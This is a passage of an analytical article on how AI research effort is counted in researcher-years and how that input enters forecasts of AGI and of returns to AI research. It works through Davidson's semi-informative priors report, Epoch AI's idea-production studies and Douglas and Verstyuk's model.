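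| Method | Doctoral student | Data engineer | Professor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element AI, conference authors | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Azad and Banu, conferences added together | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Tencent Research Institute, industry only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tencent Research Institute, industry and universities | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita | about 0 | less than 2 | about 0 | less than 2 |

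Some of the totals are correct only because errors cancel out. Adding up the counts from the 11 conferences gives five because it counts the student twice and misses the engineer. The professor's record as an author gives the right figure because the professor published nothing in half of the years and happens to spend half of each week teaching. CSET's method counts a fraction of all data engineers, so each one adds less than a whole person, whether or not that engineer works on AI.

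Element AI's 2018 search for PhD holders would leave out the student, who has no PhD yet, and the professor if their PhD dates from before 2015. It would count the engineer only if they had a recent PhD and the right terms in an online profile.

None of these methods measures working time. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one. This would correct Tencent's figure for the professor from two to one, but it requires knowing how people divide their time, which author lists and job postings don't record.

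It is harder to decide whether to count data engineers. Modern AI systems depend heavily on their training data, and a lab that lost all its engineers would soon stop producing research. But programmers and technicians also supported AI research in the 1970s, and few of them appear in the records of that time. Counting such staff only in recent years would exaggerate the field's growth. For a cumulative total, applying the same rule to every decade probably matters more than whether the rule is broad or narrow.

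### Research done by AI systems

Headcounts became a weaker measure of research effort in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems took on more of the work, including programming and running experiments. If the doctoral student hands most of the coding to AI agents and runs twice as many experiments, every method in the table still counts one person. Earlier tools also saved researchers time, but an agent that completes a whole task can do work a junior colleague would otherwise have done. A lab that uses agents instead of hiring could therefore do more research while its headcount stays level or falls.

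None of the headcounts above includes work done by AI agents, and there is no agreed unit for it. Running time is easy to record but hard to interpret, since a thousand copies of an agent may all try the same idea. Estimating how long a person would have needed for the same work gives an answer in researcher-years, but it overstates the agents' contribution when they run thousands of experiments that no one would have thought worth a person's time.

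A third approach is to ask how many extra researchers would have produced the same increase in progress, which depends on how much progress extra researchers bring. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent thought that half the research effort would have meant 25% less progress over the previous decade. If the same relationship holds for increases, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a third, and doubling the speed takes about five times as many researchers. A lab that worked twice as fast because of AI would then count as about five times its human staff, rather than twice its staff as it would if progress were proportional to effort.

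Leaving out AI labour still makes a fairly small difference to the cumulative total. If AI labour had doubled the field's research effort throughout the past two years, including it would raise the total since 1956 by about 17% with headcount growth of 10% a year, or by about 31% with growth of 20%. The ninefold gap between the two headcounts that Davidson lists is a much larger source of error. Under the same assumption, though, the human headcount would already capture only half of the field's current effort, so a forecast based on it would start too low.

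## The growth rate in Open Philanthropy's semi-informative priors report

Davidson gathered headcounts, paper counts and attendance figures to estimate the growth rate of AI researcher-years. His 2021 report gives no total because the forecast doesn't need one. If two fields have both grown by 11% a year since 1956, the model gives them the same chance of building AGI by 2036, even if one has accumulated a hundred times as many researcher-years as the other. This follows from how he defines a trial, which depends on an economic model of research.

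### Laplace's rule and the first-trial probability

The model leaves out almost everything people know about AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much time, research and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability this person could reasonably give to AGI by 2036.

Davidson starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster pretends to have seen one success and one failure, which Davidson calls virtual observations. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is one success out of n + 2 observations, or 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20%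 for the 16 years to 2036.

The trouble is that the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore keeps the one virtual success but adds many more virtual failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

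m / (N + n + m − 1)

His central value for N is 300. With 64 years of failure and 16 years to come, the forecast is 16/379, or 4.2%. The failures lower the chance of success in the next year from 1/300 to 1/364, and they lower the 16-year forecast from 5.1% to 4.2%. They make little difference because someone who starts with N = 300 already expects the job to take centuries.

The value of 1/300 is mostly a judgement. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he gets a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transform work suggests a value below 1/130, and the time mathematicians take to settle well-known conjectures suggests about 1/170. He considers all these arguments weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

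(A guide to the model, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make the forecast about 15%.)

### The researcher-year trial

A calendar year counts as one trial regardless of how many people worked on AI that year. Davidson replaces it with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. A trial therefore takes 10 researcher-years when the total is 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years when the total is a million.

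He derives this definition from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ r(t) A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, r(t) is the headcount at time t, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive if φ is above zero, and make new discoveries harder to find if it is below zero.

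Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over all past time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δR

where R is the total researcher-years so far. Solving for A gives

A = cR^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

where c is another constant. A 1% increase in R therefore always multiplies A by 1.01^m. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, and each extra 1% of researcher-years improves the technology by 2.01%, however old or large the field is.

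The derivation needs two more assumptions. One is that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers, so a field with ten times as many researchers would improve ten times as fast in percentage terms. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady rate, which is good evidence that φ is less than 1.

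The other assumption is that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson has less evidence for this one. It seems to him that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each further 1% of progress, and he wants a model that reflects uncertainty of several orders of magnitude about how much research AGI will take. Both reasons are sensible, but the assumption would be hard to test because nobody has a scale for measuring A.

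### Two definitions he rejected

The most obvious way to define a trial in researcher-years is to count each researcher-year as one trial. Davidson rejects this definition because it ignores diminishing returns. Under the growth equation, it would be right if φ were exactly 1, which the evidence doesn't support, or if equal absolute increases in A, rather than equal percentage increases, had the same chance of producing AGI.

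This definition also has strange consequences in a growing field. At 11% growth, each year adds researcher-years equal to 11% of all those before it. After enough failures, the chance of success in the next year settles at 0.11/1.11, or about 10%, so it would be as high after 1,000 years of failure as after 200. When he tried this definition with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, it gave a 71% chance of AGI by 2036.

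The other rejected definition makes the number of trials in a year proportional to the logarithm of that year's headcount. A year with 10,000 researchers therefore has twice as many trials as a year with 100. This allows for diminishing returns to adding people within a year, but not for ideas becoming harder to find from one year to the next. He thinks the results look plausible but sees no simple connection to the growth equation.

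Both of these definitions require an estimate of the size of the field. Suppose that each researcher-year is a trial and that a forecaster sets the first-trial probability of AGI at one in 10 million. If the field had accumulated 1 million researcher-years by 2020 and that total grows by 11% a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 28%. If the 2020 total was 100,000 and grows at the same rate, the chance is 4%. A tenfold disagreement about the total would then matter about as much as anything else in the model.

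### Why the size of the total cancels out

With Davidson's preferred definition, the number of trials between two dates depends only on the ratio of the totals at those dates:

number of trials = ln(R₂/R₁) / ln 1.01

Multiplying both totals by ten doesn't change the ratio between them. If the headcount has always grown at the same rate, the total grows at that rate too, so the growth rate is enough to calculate the ratio. At 11% a year, there are 671 trials between 1956 and 2020 and 168 more by 2036. At 4.3% a year, there are 271 trials in the first period and 68 in the second.

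Davidson also doesn't need a value for δ, or for φ beyond its being less than 1, because these constants cancel out when he compares AI with other fields that he assumes follow the same growth equation. For the same reason, he argues that it doesn't matter if researchers duplicate each other's work. Raising the headcount to a power below 1 can account for duplication, but it slows AI and the comparison fields in the same proportion.

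The size of the field in 1956 can still matter a little. If nobody had done AI research before Dartmouth, the total would have started at zero, and the first researcher-year would have been an infinite percentage increase, which would count as an infinite number of trials. Davidson avoids this by assuming that the total was already growing steadily in 1956. With ten researchers and 11% growth, the count of trials starts from about 96 earlier researcher-years. If there had been only ten earlier researcher-years, there would have been about 227 more failed trials, and the central forecast would fall from 8.0% to 7.2%.

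### The central forecast

Davidson sets the chance of success per trial so that a field growing at an ordinary rate gets the same forecast as it did with calendar years. For the ordinary rate he uses 4.3% a year, which Bloom and colleagues calculated as the average growth in the effective number of researchers in US research and development between 1930 and 2014. AI would have grown at this rate if it had remained a constant share of US research.

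If AI research actually grows by 11% a year, each year contains k times as many trials as an ordinary year, where

k = ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) ≈ 2.48

The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. Putting these into the earlier formula, without the −1, which becomes negligible when the trials are small, gives

16k / (300 + 80k) = 39.7 / 498.3 ≈ 8.0%

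Davidson's own calculation gives 7.9%. The table shows his forecasts for other growth rates and first-trial probabilities. Each first-trial probability is for a calendar year.

| Yearly growth of AI research | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (calendar-year trials) | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 11% | 7.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 7% | 14% | 11% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
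| 11% | 16% | 13% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 16% | 17% | 15% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 21% | 17% | 16% | 11% | 5.3% |

In the column for 1/300, a sevenfold increase in the growth rate, from 3% to 21%, raises the forecast less than fourfold, from 3.2% to 11%. Faster growth means more chances to succeed by 2036, but also more trials that have already failed. As k becomes very large, the formula approaches 16/80, so the forecast cannot exceed 20% at any growth rate. The first-trial probability has a larger effect. At 11% growth, the forecast is almost five times as high with a first-trial probability of 1/50 as with 1/1000.

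The start date and the number of virtual successes matter least. Starting the count in 2000, when, by Davidson's estimate, computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable, raises the central forecast from 8% to 10%. Using half a virtual success, which makes the forecaster learn more from each failure, lowers it to 6%.

The 4.3% benchmark is as important as AI's own growth rate, because only the ratio of their logarithms enters the formula. Davidson points out that a few large, slow fields may hold down the average for all US research, while small fields grow faster. AI was a small field for most of its history, so this is a serious concern. As a stricter benchmark he tries 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, and the forecast falls to 5.1%. (The table of these results in his appendix has 4.3% in its heading, but the numbers fit 8.6%.)

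His overall forecast for 2036 is also about 8%, but it combines the results from three kinds of trial, based on calendar years (4%), researcher-years (8%), and the computing power used to train the largest AI system (15%). Each kind starts with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI can't be built.

### The sources for the growth rate

Davidson found no source that directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers, so he collected proxies in an appendix. The last column below gives the formula's result for each proxy, using a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a benchmark of 4.3%.

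| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest conferences, 2011–2018 | 21% | 10.9% |
| Toby Ord, unpublished article, upper bound | 12% | 8.4% |
| Toby Ord, unpublished article, lower bound | 3% | 3.2% |
| OECD, AI publications, 1980–2019 | 9% | 7.1% |
| OECD, AI publications, last ten years | 3% | 3.2% |
| 22,400 published researchers, assuming ten in 1956 | 13% | 8.7% |
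| 200,000 researchers "in tech", assuming ten in 1956 | 17% | 10.0% |
| AI Index 2019, peer-reviewed papers, 1998–2018 | 11.4% | 8.1% |

The two headcounts differ ninefold because they cover different people, but they lead to similar forecasts of 8.7% and 10.0%. Over more than sixty years, a ninefold difference in the final headcount adds only about four percentage points to the yearly growth rate. The choice of headcount therefore hardly affects this forecast, although it does matter for a cumulative total.

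The assumption of ten researchers in 1956 matters about as much. Assuming fifty instead lowers the growth rate implied by 22,400 researchers from 13% to 10%, and the forecast from 8.7% to 7.6%. Davidson doesn't explain the figure of ten, but only a large error in it would change the conclusion.

The OECD figures are harder to dismiss. If publications grew by 9% a year over the whole period but by only 3% in the last decade, they must have grown by about 11% a year before that. The slowdown is surprising, since the last decade included the boom in deep learning. *Artificial intelligence* (2020), a summary by the publisher Elsevier, reports instead that growth in its own database, Scopus, accelerated between 1998 and 2017, to more than 12% a year. Changes in what the databases covered, or in which papers they counted as AI, could explain the difference. Conference attendance grew by 21% a year,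 but that figure doesn't settle the matter because it favours the conferences that grew most.

### The paper count in the AI Index 2019

Davidson prefers a growth rate of 11.4% a year, which he takes from *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham et al., 2019). But the report's opening highlights give the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers between 1998 and 2018 as "more than 300%". A 300% increase is a fourfold rise, which over twenty years is only 7.2% a year.

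His appendix gives the numbers behind the higher rate. The yearly count of papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429, a factor of 8.6. This is an increase of about 757%, or 11.3% a year, which is close to his figure. "More than 300%" is true of such an increase, but it would be an odd way to describe it.

The most likely explanation is a slip in the highlights. In the chapter on research, Perrault and colleagues write that AI's share of all published papers grew threefold over the same twenty years, to 3% of journal papers and 9% of conference papers. The sentence in the highlights includes the same 3% and 9%, but gives the growth as a rise in volume. Someone seems to have turned "three-fold" into "300%" and the share of papers into the number of papers. (A threefold rise is in fact an increase of 200%.)

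The other numbers support this reading. If AI papers rose 8.6-fold while their share of all papers tripled, the total number of papers rose about 2.9-fold, or 5.4% a year, which is believable for science as a whole. If AI papers had only quadrupled, the total would have risen by just a third in twenty years, or about 1.4% a year, which is far too little for a period when Chinese research expanded so quickly. Elsevier's figure of more than 12% in recent years, from the same database, also fits an average of 11% better than one of 7%, although slow early growth could make it compatible with either.

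So the figures can be reconciled, and 11.4% is a fair reading of the AI Index. If the lower rate were correct, the central forecast would fall from 8.1% to 6.1%. Researcher-years have a weight of 30% in the overall forecast, so the direct effect on it would be a little over half a percentage point.

A lower growth rate would also affect the forecast indirectly, because Davidson uses the growth rate to estimate how much computing power matters compared with research. OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so Davidson concludes that one doubling of researcher-years is worth roughly five doublings of computing power. At 7% growth, the total would have risen by only two-thirds of a doubling, and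 one doubling of researcher-years would be worth about eight doublings of computing power. Computing power would then count for less, which would also lower the part of the forecast based on it.

It is less certain that growth in papers should be compared with the 4.3% benchmark, because the papers come from all over the world and the benchmark covers researchers in the United States. According to Perrault and colleagues, China's share of AI papers rose from 10% in 2000 to 28% in 2018. Without China, AI papers would have grown by about 10% a year instead of 11.4%. Comparing AI papers with papers in all subjects avoids the mismatch. If 5.4% is the ordinary rate and 11.3% is AI's, k is about 2.05 and the forecast is about 7%.

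Adjusting for longer author lists would move the forecast in the other direction. The number of authors per AI paper has grown by a little over 2% a year since 1990, so if each author's output stayed constant, the number of researchers grew faster than the number of papers. Adding 2 percentage points to AI's growth rate raises the forecast to about 9%. But author lists have grown in other subjects too, so part of the increase should go into the benchmark. All these corrections affect the forecast much less than the choice between first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000.

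### Objections to constant growth

The calculation assumes that AI research grew at one rate from 1956 and will keep growing at that rate until 2036. The field has gone through booms and winters, so this assumption is false, but Davidson concludes that slower growth in the past would not change the forecast by much. He compares steady growth of 16% with growth of 11% until 2020 and 16% after that.

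Slower growth in the past has two opposing effects. Fewer trials have failed, which raises the forecast. But the total is larger relative to the present headcount, so each year's work adds a smaller percentage to it. When headcount growth jumps from 11% to 16% in 2020, growth in the total starts near 11% and takes years to catch up. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the two effects almost cancel, and the forecast is between 9.6% and 9.7% whether or not past growth was slower. With 1/100, the forecast is about 16% with slower past growth and 15% without it.

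This reply is correct, but it qualifies the claim that only growth matters. When growth varies, the forecast also depends on the ratio of the total to the current headcount. The absolute size still cancels out, so a field whose total is ten times its headcount gets the same forecast whether the headcount is 20,000 or 200,000, as long as past and future growth are the same in both cases.

The effect is larger when growth slows down. Suppose the OECD figures are right, and AI research grew by about 11% a year until 2009 and 3% a year from then until 2036. Using 3% for the whole period gives a forecast of 3.2%. Using both rates gives about 4%, because the total was still small enough in 2020 for each year's work to increase it by more than 3%.

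Another objection is that exponential growth can't last. Davidson agrees, and calculates that if the number of researchers grew from 22,000 by 12.9% a year, it would reach about 360 million by 2100, roughly 5% of today's world population. He expects the number to level off by then. This doesn't affect the forecast to 2036 unless growth slows much sooner. For later years, he assumes the growth rate falls to 4.3%.

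Levelling off does change the very long run. Once the headcount is constant, the total grows by a smaller percentage each year, so trials become rarer. If the headcount grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, the model gives a 32% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years, compared with 3% for calendar-year trials. Davidson is comfortable with such long tails, but notes that they follow from excluding research by AI systems. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, effort can keep growing after the number of people levels off.

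### Objections to the trial model

Researchers build on earlier results, so research isn't a series of independent attempts that each have the same chance of success. AGI probably requires many steps in order, so it could hardly have appeared in 1957. Davidson accepts this and gives three replies.

He first points out that a forecaster can start counting later, for example in 1966 if AGI was impossible in the first ten years. For researcher-years, this raises the central forecast only from 8.0% to 8.4%, so the unrealistic early years have little effect on it. He admits that a sudden jump from no chance to some chance in 1966 is itself unrealistic.

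His second reply is to model the steps explicitly, using versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, either in any order or one after another. These give much lower probabilities in the early decades, but after 20 to 50 years they agree with the simple model to within a factor of two. This is because he doesn't specify how many steps remain, so after several decades there is a fair chance that only a few are left.

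This agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing what remains to be achieved. If a forecaster is sure that three independent achievements are still missing, and people have been trying for each since 1956, the chance of all three by 2036 falls below 1%, even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2. Davidson considers independence too strong an assumption, since progress on one AI problem often helps with others. That seems right, but the forecast still depends on a judgement about the remaining steps, which the model was meant to avoid.

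The third reply is that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the amount of research that AGI will take. If the distribution is reasonable, the trials needn't describe how research really works. He argues that other reasonable distributions, given the same inputs, would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, but he calls the argument inconclusive and lists several distributions he didn't test.

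Critics might object that the same method would give a respectable probability to absurd events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different, because people have looked for the stone for far longer, few researchers work on it now, and it is much more likely to be impossible. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the results depend on the inputs. He responds more completely to the complaint that research is continuous and doesn't come in steps of 1%. He ran the calculations with steps of 0.01%, and even smaller steps didn't change the results.

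Davidson raises one drawback that he does not answer. People and money tend to flow into a field when it is doing well, so fast growth in AI research is evidence that earlier research succeeded. The model counts the extra researcher-years but does not treat their arrival as evidence of progress, so it may underestimate the chance of AGI during a boom.

The model also excludes direct evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence should lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI systems could not yet do things like conduct scientific research or write a novel. AI systems have since improved so much that this kind of evidence now points towards a higher forecast. The model can only take account of the years that pass without AGI, which lower its forecast. When Davidson added the assumption that nobody would build AGI by 2025, his overall forecast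 for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

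## Research effort as an input in Epoch's studies of AI progress

In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu compared progress on 93 machine-learning benchmarks with the research effort behind it, estimated from publication data. He found that research productivity was falling, meaning that the same amount of work brought less improvement. Besiroglu later co-wrote the main study of this kind for Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that began as a volunteer group in 2021.

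Epoch's studies measure research effort for particular areas of software, for single companies and, in one case, for the whole US economy. Epoch AI lists databases on AI hardware, computing power, investment and data centres, and collects staff numbers at AI companies. It has no headcount of AI researchers covering the years since 1956.

### Why these studies need a research input

A program that becomes twice as efficient in a year may have improved because the research was easy or because thousands of people worked on it. To tell the difference, a study needs a measure of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a more general form of the growth equation behind Davidson's trials:

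(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, I is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to add researchers at any one time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. Davidson's version is the case where λ is 1 and β is 1 − φ.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. If the input grows steadily for long enough, efficiency grows r times as fast, so

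r = g_A / g_I

where g_A and g_I are the growth rates of efficiency and input. Doubling the input then eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

Epoch is mainly interested in what happens if AI systems take over all the research. More efficient AI then means more research input, so I is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Epoch points out that this may overstate the case for a speed-up, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

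An error in the size of the input doesn't affect r, because θ absorbs it, but an error in the input's growth rate does. If the true growth rate is 20% a year and a study uses 10%, its estimate of r will be about twice as high as it should be, which could easily put the estimate above 1 when the true value is below 1.

### Effective researchers

Research input can be measured from spending instead of headcount. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* treats economic growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Erdil and colleagues explain that, for the US economy, the effective number is investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a country invests $10 billion and these men earn $100,000 on average, it has 100,000 effective researchers.

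An effective researcher is roughly a researcher adjusted for quality, as measured by pay, so someone who earns twice the average counts as two people. The method works poorly over long periods, since a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. It would also give odd results for AI companies. If a company spends two-thirds of its research money on computing power and pays average wages, the method gives three effective researchers for every real one.

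Between 1948 and 2014, the effective number of US researchers grew by 5.15% a year and US productivity by 1.41%. (Davidson's benchmark of 4.3% also comes from Bloom and colleagues but starts in 1930.) Dividing productivity growth by researcher growth gives returns to research effort of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data and got 0.25.

They also found surprisingly weak evidence that this input affects productivity at all. A model in which the number of researchers has no effect (λ = 0) fits almost as well, and the difference in fit is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The number of researchers and productivity both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Anyone who uses the estimate therefore has to assume the input is the right one, though the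 result doesn't show that research is useless.

### Counting authors in four areas of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns in four areas of software. As the input, they counted how many different people had written papers that OpenAlex, a publication database, lists under each subject. For computer vision, they included only papers also labeled "deep learning". Two of the areas, SAT solvers and linear programming, are outside machine learning. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming is a method for finding the best allocation of limited resources.

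These studies report the growth in efficiency and its ratio to the growth in authors, but not the growth in authors itself. The fourth column of the table is calculated from those two figures.

| Area | Years | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors per year | Returns to research (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
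| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

Growth of 89% a year means nearly 600 times as many authors after ten years. The number of AI papers of all kinds grew by only about 9% a year over much of the same period. Most of the difference arises because the 89% figure covers only authors who used deep learning for computer vision. Few people did this in 2012, and an established vision researcher who switched to it later would count as a new author.

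Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures can grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a lower base. It isn't obvious which kind to use, because deep-learning researchers probably did most of the work that improved vision systems after 2012 but also relied on ideas from the rest of AI. If the input had grown by 9% a year, dividing the growth rates would give returns of about 11 instead of 1.45. Doubling the research would then make vision software more than 1,600 times as efficient, which is not credible.

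The wide intervals reflect how little data there is. Each estimate uses a single average rate of improvement, so Erdil and colleagues can't test whether the equation fits. The rate for SAT solvers is especially rough. It combines Moore's law with another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. (Epoch's summary says that none of the four estimates is significantly above 1, but the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it.)

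### How the studies add up effort

These studies do accumulate effort, but only between the first and last years of their data. Solving the growth equation gives

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I(t)^λ dt

where the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. If λ is 1 and I is a headcount, the integral is the number of researcher-years worked between those dates. If λ is below 1, it gives less weight to each researcher in years when there are many of them.

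Dividing the growth rates can mislead because efficiency in the equation depends on accumulated effort, which grows much faster than yearly effort in a young project. Suppose ten people start a program and work on it for ten years. Yearly effort doesn't grow, so dividing by its growth rate gives infinite returns. But the total rises from 10 researcher-years after the first year to 100 after the tenth. If efficiency quadruples over that time and λ is 1, the returns are log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6.

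Erdil and colleagues found a large gap between the two methods for Stockfish, a free chess program. They measure research input by the number of tests developers run on proposed changes. Between 2013 and 2024, the number of tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, and the ratio of these rates gives returns of 2.4. Their model, fitted to 255 observations, gives 0.83.

The fitted λ for Stockfish is 0.39, so a day with twice as many tests contributes only 31% more. The model's cumulative total therefore can't be read as a count of tests, let alone of researcher-years. Stockfish has the best data of the software studies, and the tests have a statistically significant effect on progress (p = 0.004). But cause and effect are hard to separate even with these data, because developers may run more tests when the project is going well.

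### Staff at AI companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) announced a public database of revenue, funding, computing costs and staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the documentation, *AI companies*, the staff figures come from company statements and press reports and are meant to cover full-time, permanent employees. The documentation describes 51 staff records, including one that lists 52 people at OpenAI in 2016.

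Epoch's staff figures are not fully comparable. For Google, Epoch counts only the main AI division, but OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work in other divisions. Reports of staff numbers also appear at irregular intervals, so to calculate revenue per employee, Epoch had to assume that staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

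Many of these employees are not researchers, and the proportion may be rising. Epoch AI found from job postings that the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If the companies fill these vacancies in the same proportions, total staff will grow faster than research staff.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grew by a factor of 2.4 a year at Anthropic, 2 at OpenAI and 1.4 at DeepMind, Google's AI division. Some of this growth doesn't add to the worldwide number of AI researchers, because it comes from hiring people who already did AI research elsewhere, such as a professor who leaves a university for OpenAI.

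Epoch has also begun to track research effort by AI systems. Its *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices charged to outside customers, was doubling about every month in October 2026.

### A worked example with OpenAI's staff

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures of research input. The first is the number of papers in an area, which gives more weight than a count of authors to people who publish a lot. The second combines staff and computing power at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. For the second, the returns to research are

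r = g_A / (εg_K + (1 − ε)g_L)

where g_K is the growth rate of computing power, g_L is the growth rate of staff and ε is the weight on computing power. They estimate ε from the share of research money that goes on computing, which they guess to be about 0.67.

All the growth rates are continuous. Their value for g_L is 0.85, which means that staff numbers multiply by 2.3 each year. Computing power grows at 1.3 (3.7 times a year) and software efficiency at 1.1 (3 times a year). The returns are therefore

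r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The table shows what happens when one input changes and everything else stays the same.

| Assumption | Growth rate of research input | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's values | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff double every year | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Staff grow 1.4 times a year, as at DeepMind | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Computing power triples every year | 1.02 | 1.08 |
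| Staff are the only input | 0.85 | 1.29 |

The second row uses another estimate of growth at the same company, which moves the result from just below 1 to almost exactly 1. The fourth uses the growth rate Epoch found for OpenAI's spending on computing power in November 2026. Errors in staff growth have a fairly small effect here because staff have a weight of only a third. If staff were the only input, halving their growth rate would double the returns.

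Counting only OpenAI's own staff and computing power also leaves out much of the research it uses. Language models, for example, often contain "residual connections", a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill expect that staff and computing power have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth rate of the input and raise the estimated returns. But they add that ideas from outside the large companies may be less useful because nobody has tested them at the same scale.

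The choice of headcount matters less for their main question, whether progress would speed up if AI did the research. They argue that if computing power for experiments stayed fixed, the returns should be multiplied by labour's share, about a third. That reduces 0.96 to about 0.32, and the second, third and fourth rows of the table also fall well below 1. The answer then depends mainly on whether more researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, which can't be determined from a headcount.

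### Labour in Douglas and Verstyuk's model

Douglas and Verstyuk's *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* covers a much longer period, from 1970 to 2022. Their equation is

Y = AK^0.2 L^0.8

where Y is a measure of AI output, such as papers, patents or test scores. K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people, and A is a productivity term whose average they estimate from the data. The exponents come from 2017 accounts for the US research services industry, in which pay made up about 80% of the value produced.

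L is the number of people in the US whom census data classify as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. It grew faster than the overall workforce, but its growth slowed substantially after 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the category is much broader than AI. They argue that this is not a problem if AI researchers are a constant share of it, because A absorbs any fixed proportion. They also treat the average quality of these workers as constant, and point out that the workers' pay has stayed about the same distance above the national average since 1970.

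The assumption of a constant share is the weaker one, and Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt it for computers. Revenue at Nvidia, which makes the chips used for most AI work, rose from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. AI's share of computer scientists has very likely risen too, in which case L understates the growth in AI researchers.

The labour series is also hard to reconcile with their main result. Computing power doubled roughly every two years and output every ten, and they explain this five-to-one ratio by computing power's exponent of 0.2. But growth in computing power then accounts for all the growth in output, even though labour was also growing and has an exponent of 0.8. If L had grown by 5% a year, the equation would predict that output doubles about every six years.

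One possible explanation is that research productivity fell, as both Besiroglu and Bloom et al. found. Another is that computing power used for AI grew more slowly than total computing power for part of the period. Douglas and Verstyuk report that papers and patents mostly exceed the model's predictions in the early years and fall short of them in the last decade. Predictions that grow too fast would produce this pattern.

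They also remark that the AI winters don't stand out in their results, but the data could hardly have shown them. Before 2000, there is only one observation every ten years, and the first of their two winters, from 1974 to 1980, falls almost entirely between two observations.

Douglas and Verstyuk treat computing power as a stock, adding each year's investment and subtracting depreciation, but they don't accumulate research effort in the same way. L is the number of people working that year. This makes sense for explaining yearly papers, which that year's researchers write, but less sense for test scores, which also depend on what earlier researchers discovered.

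### Research input in recent forecasting models

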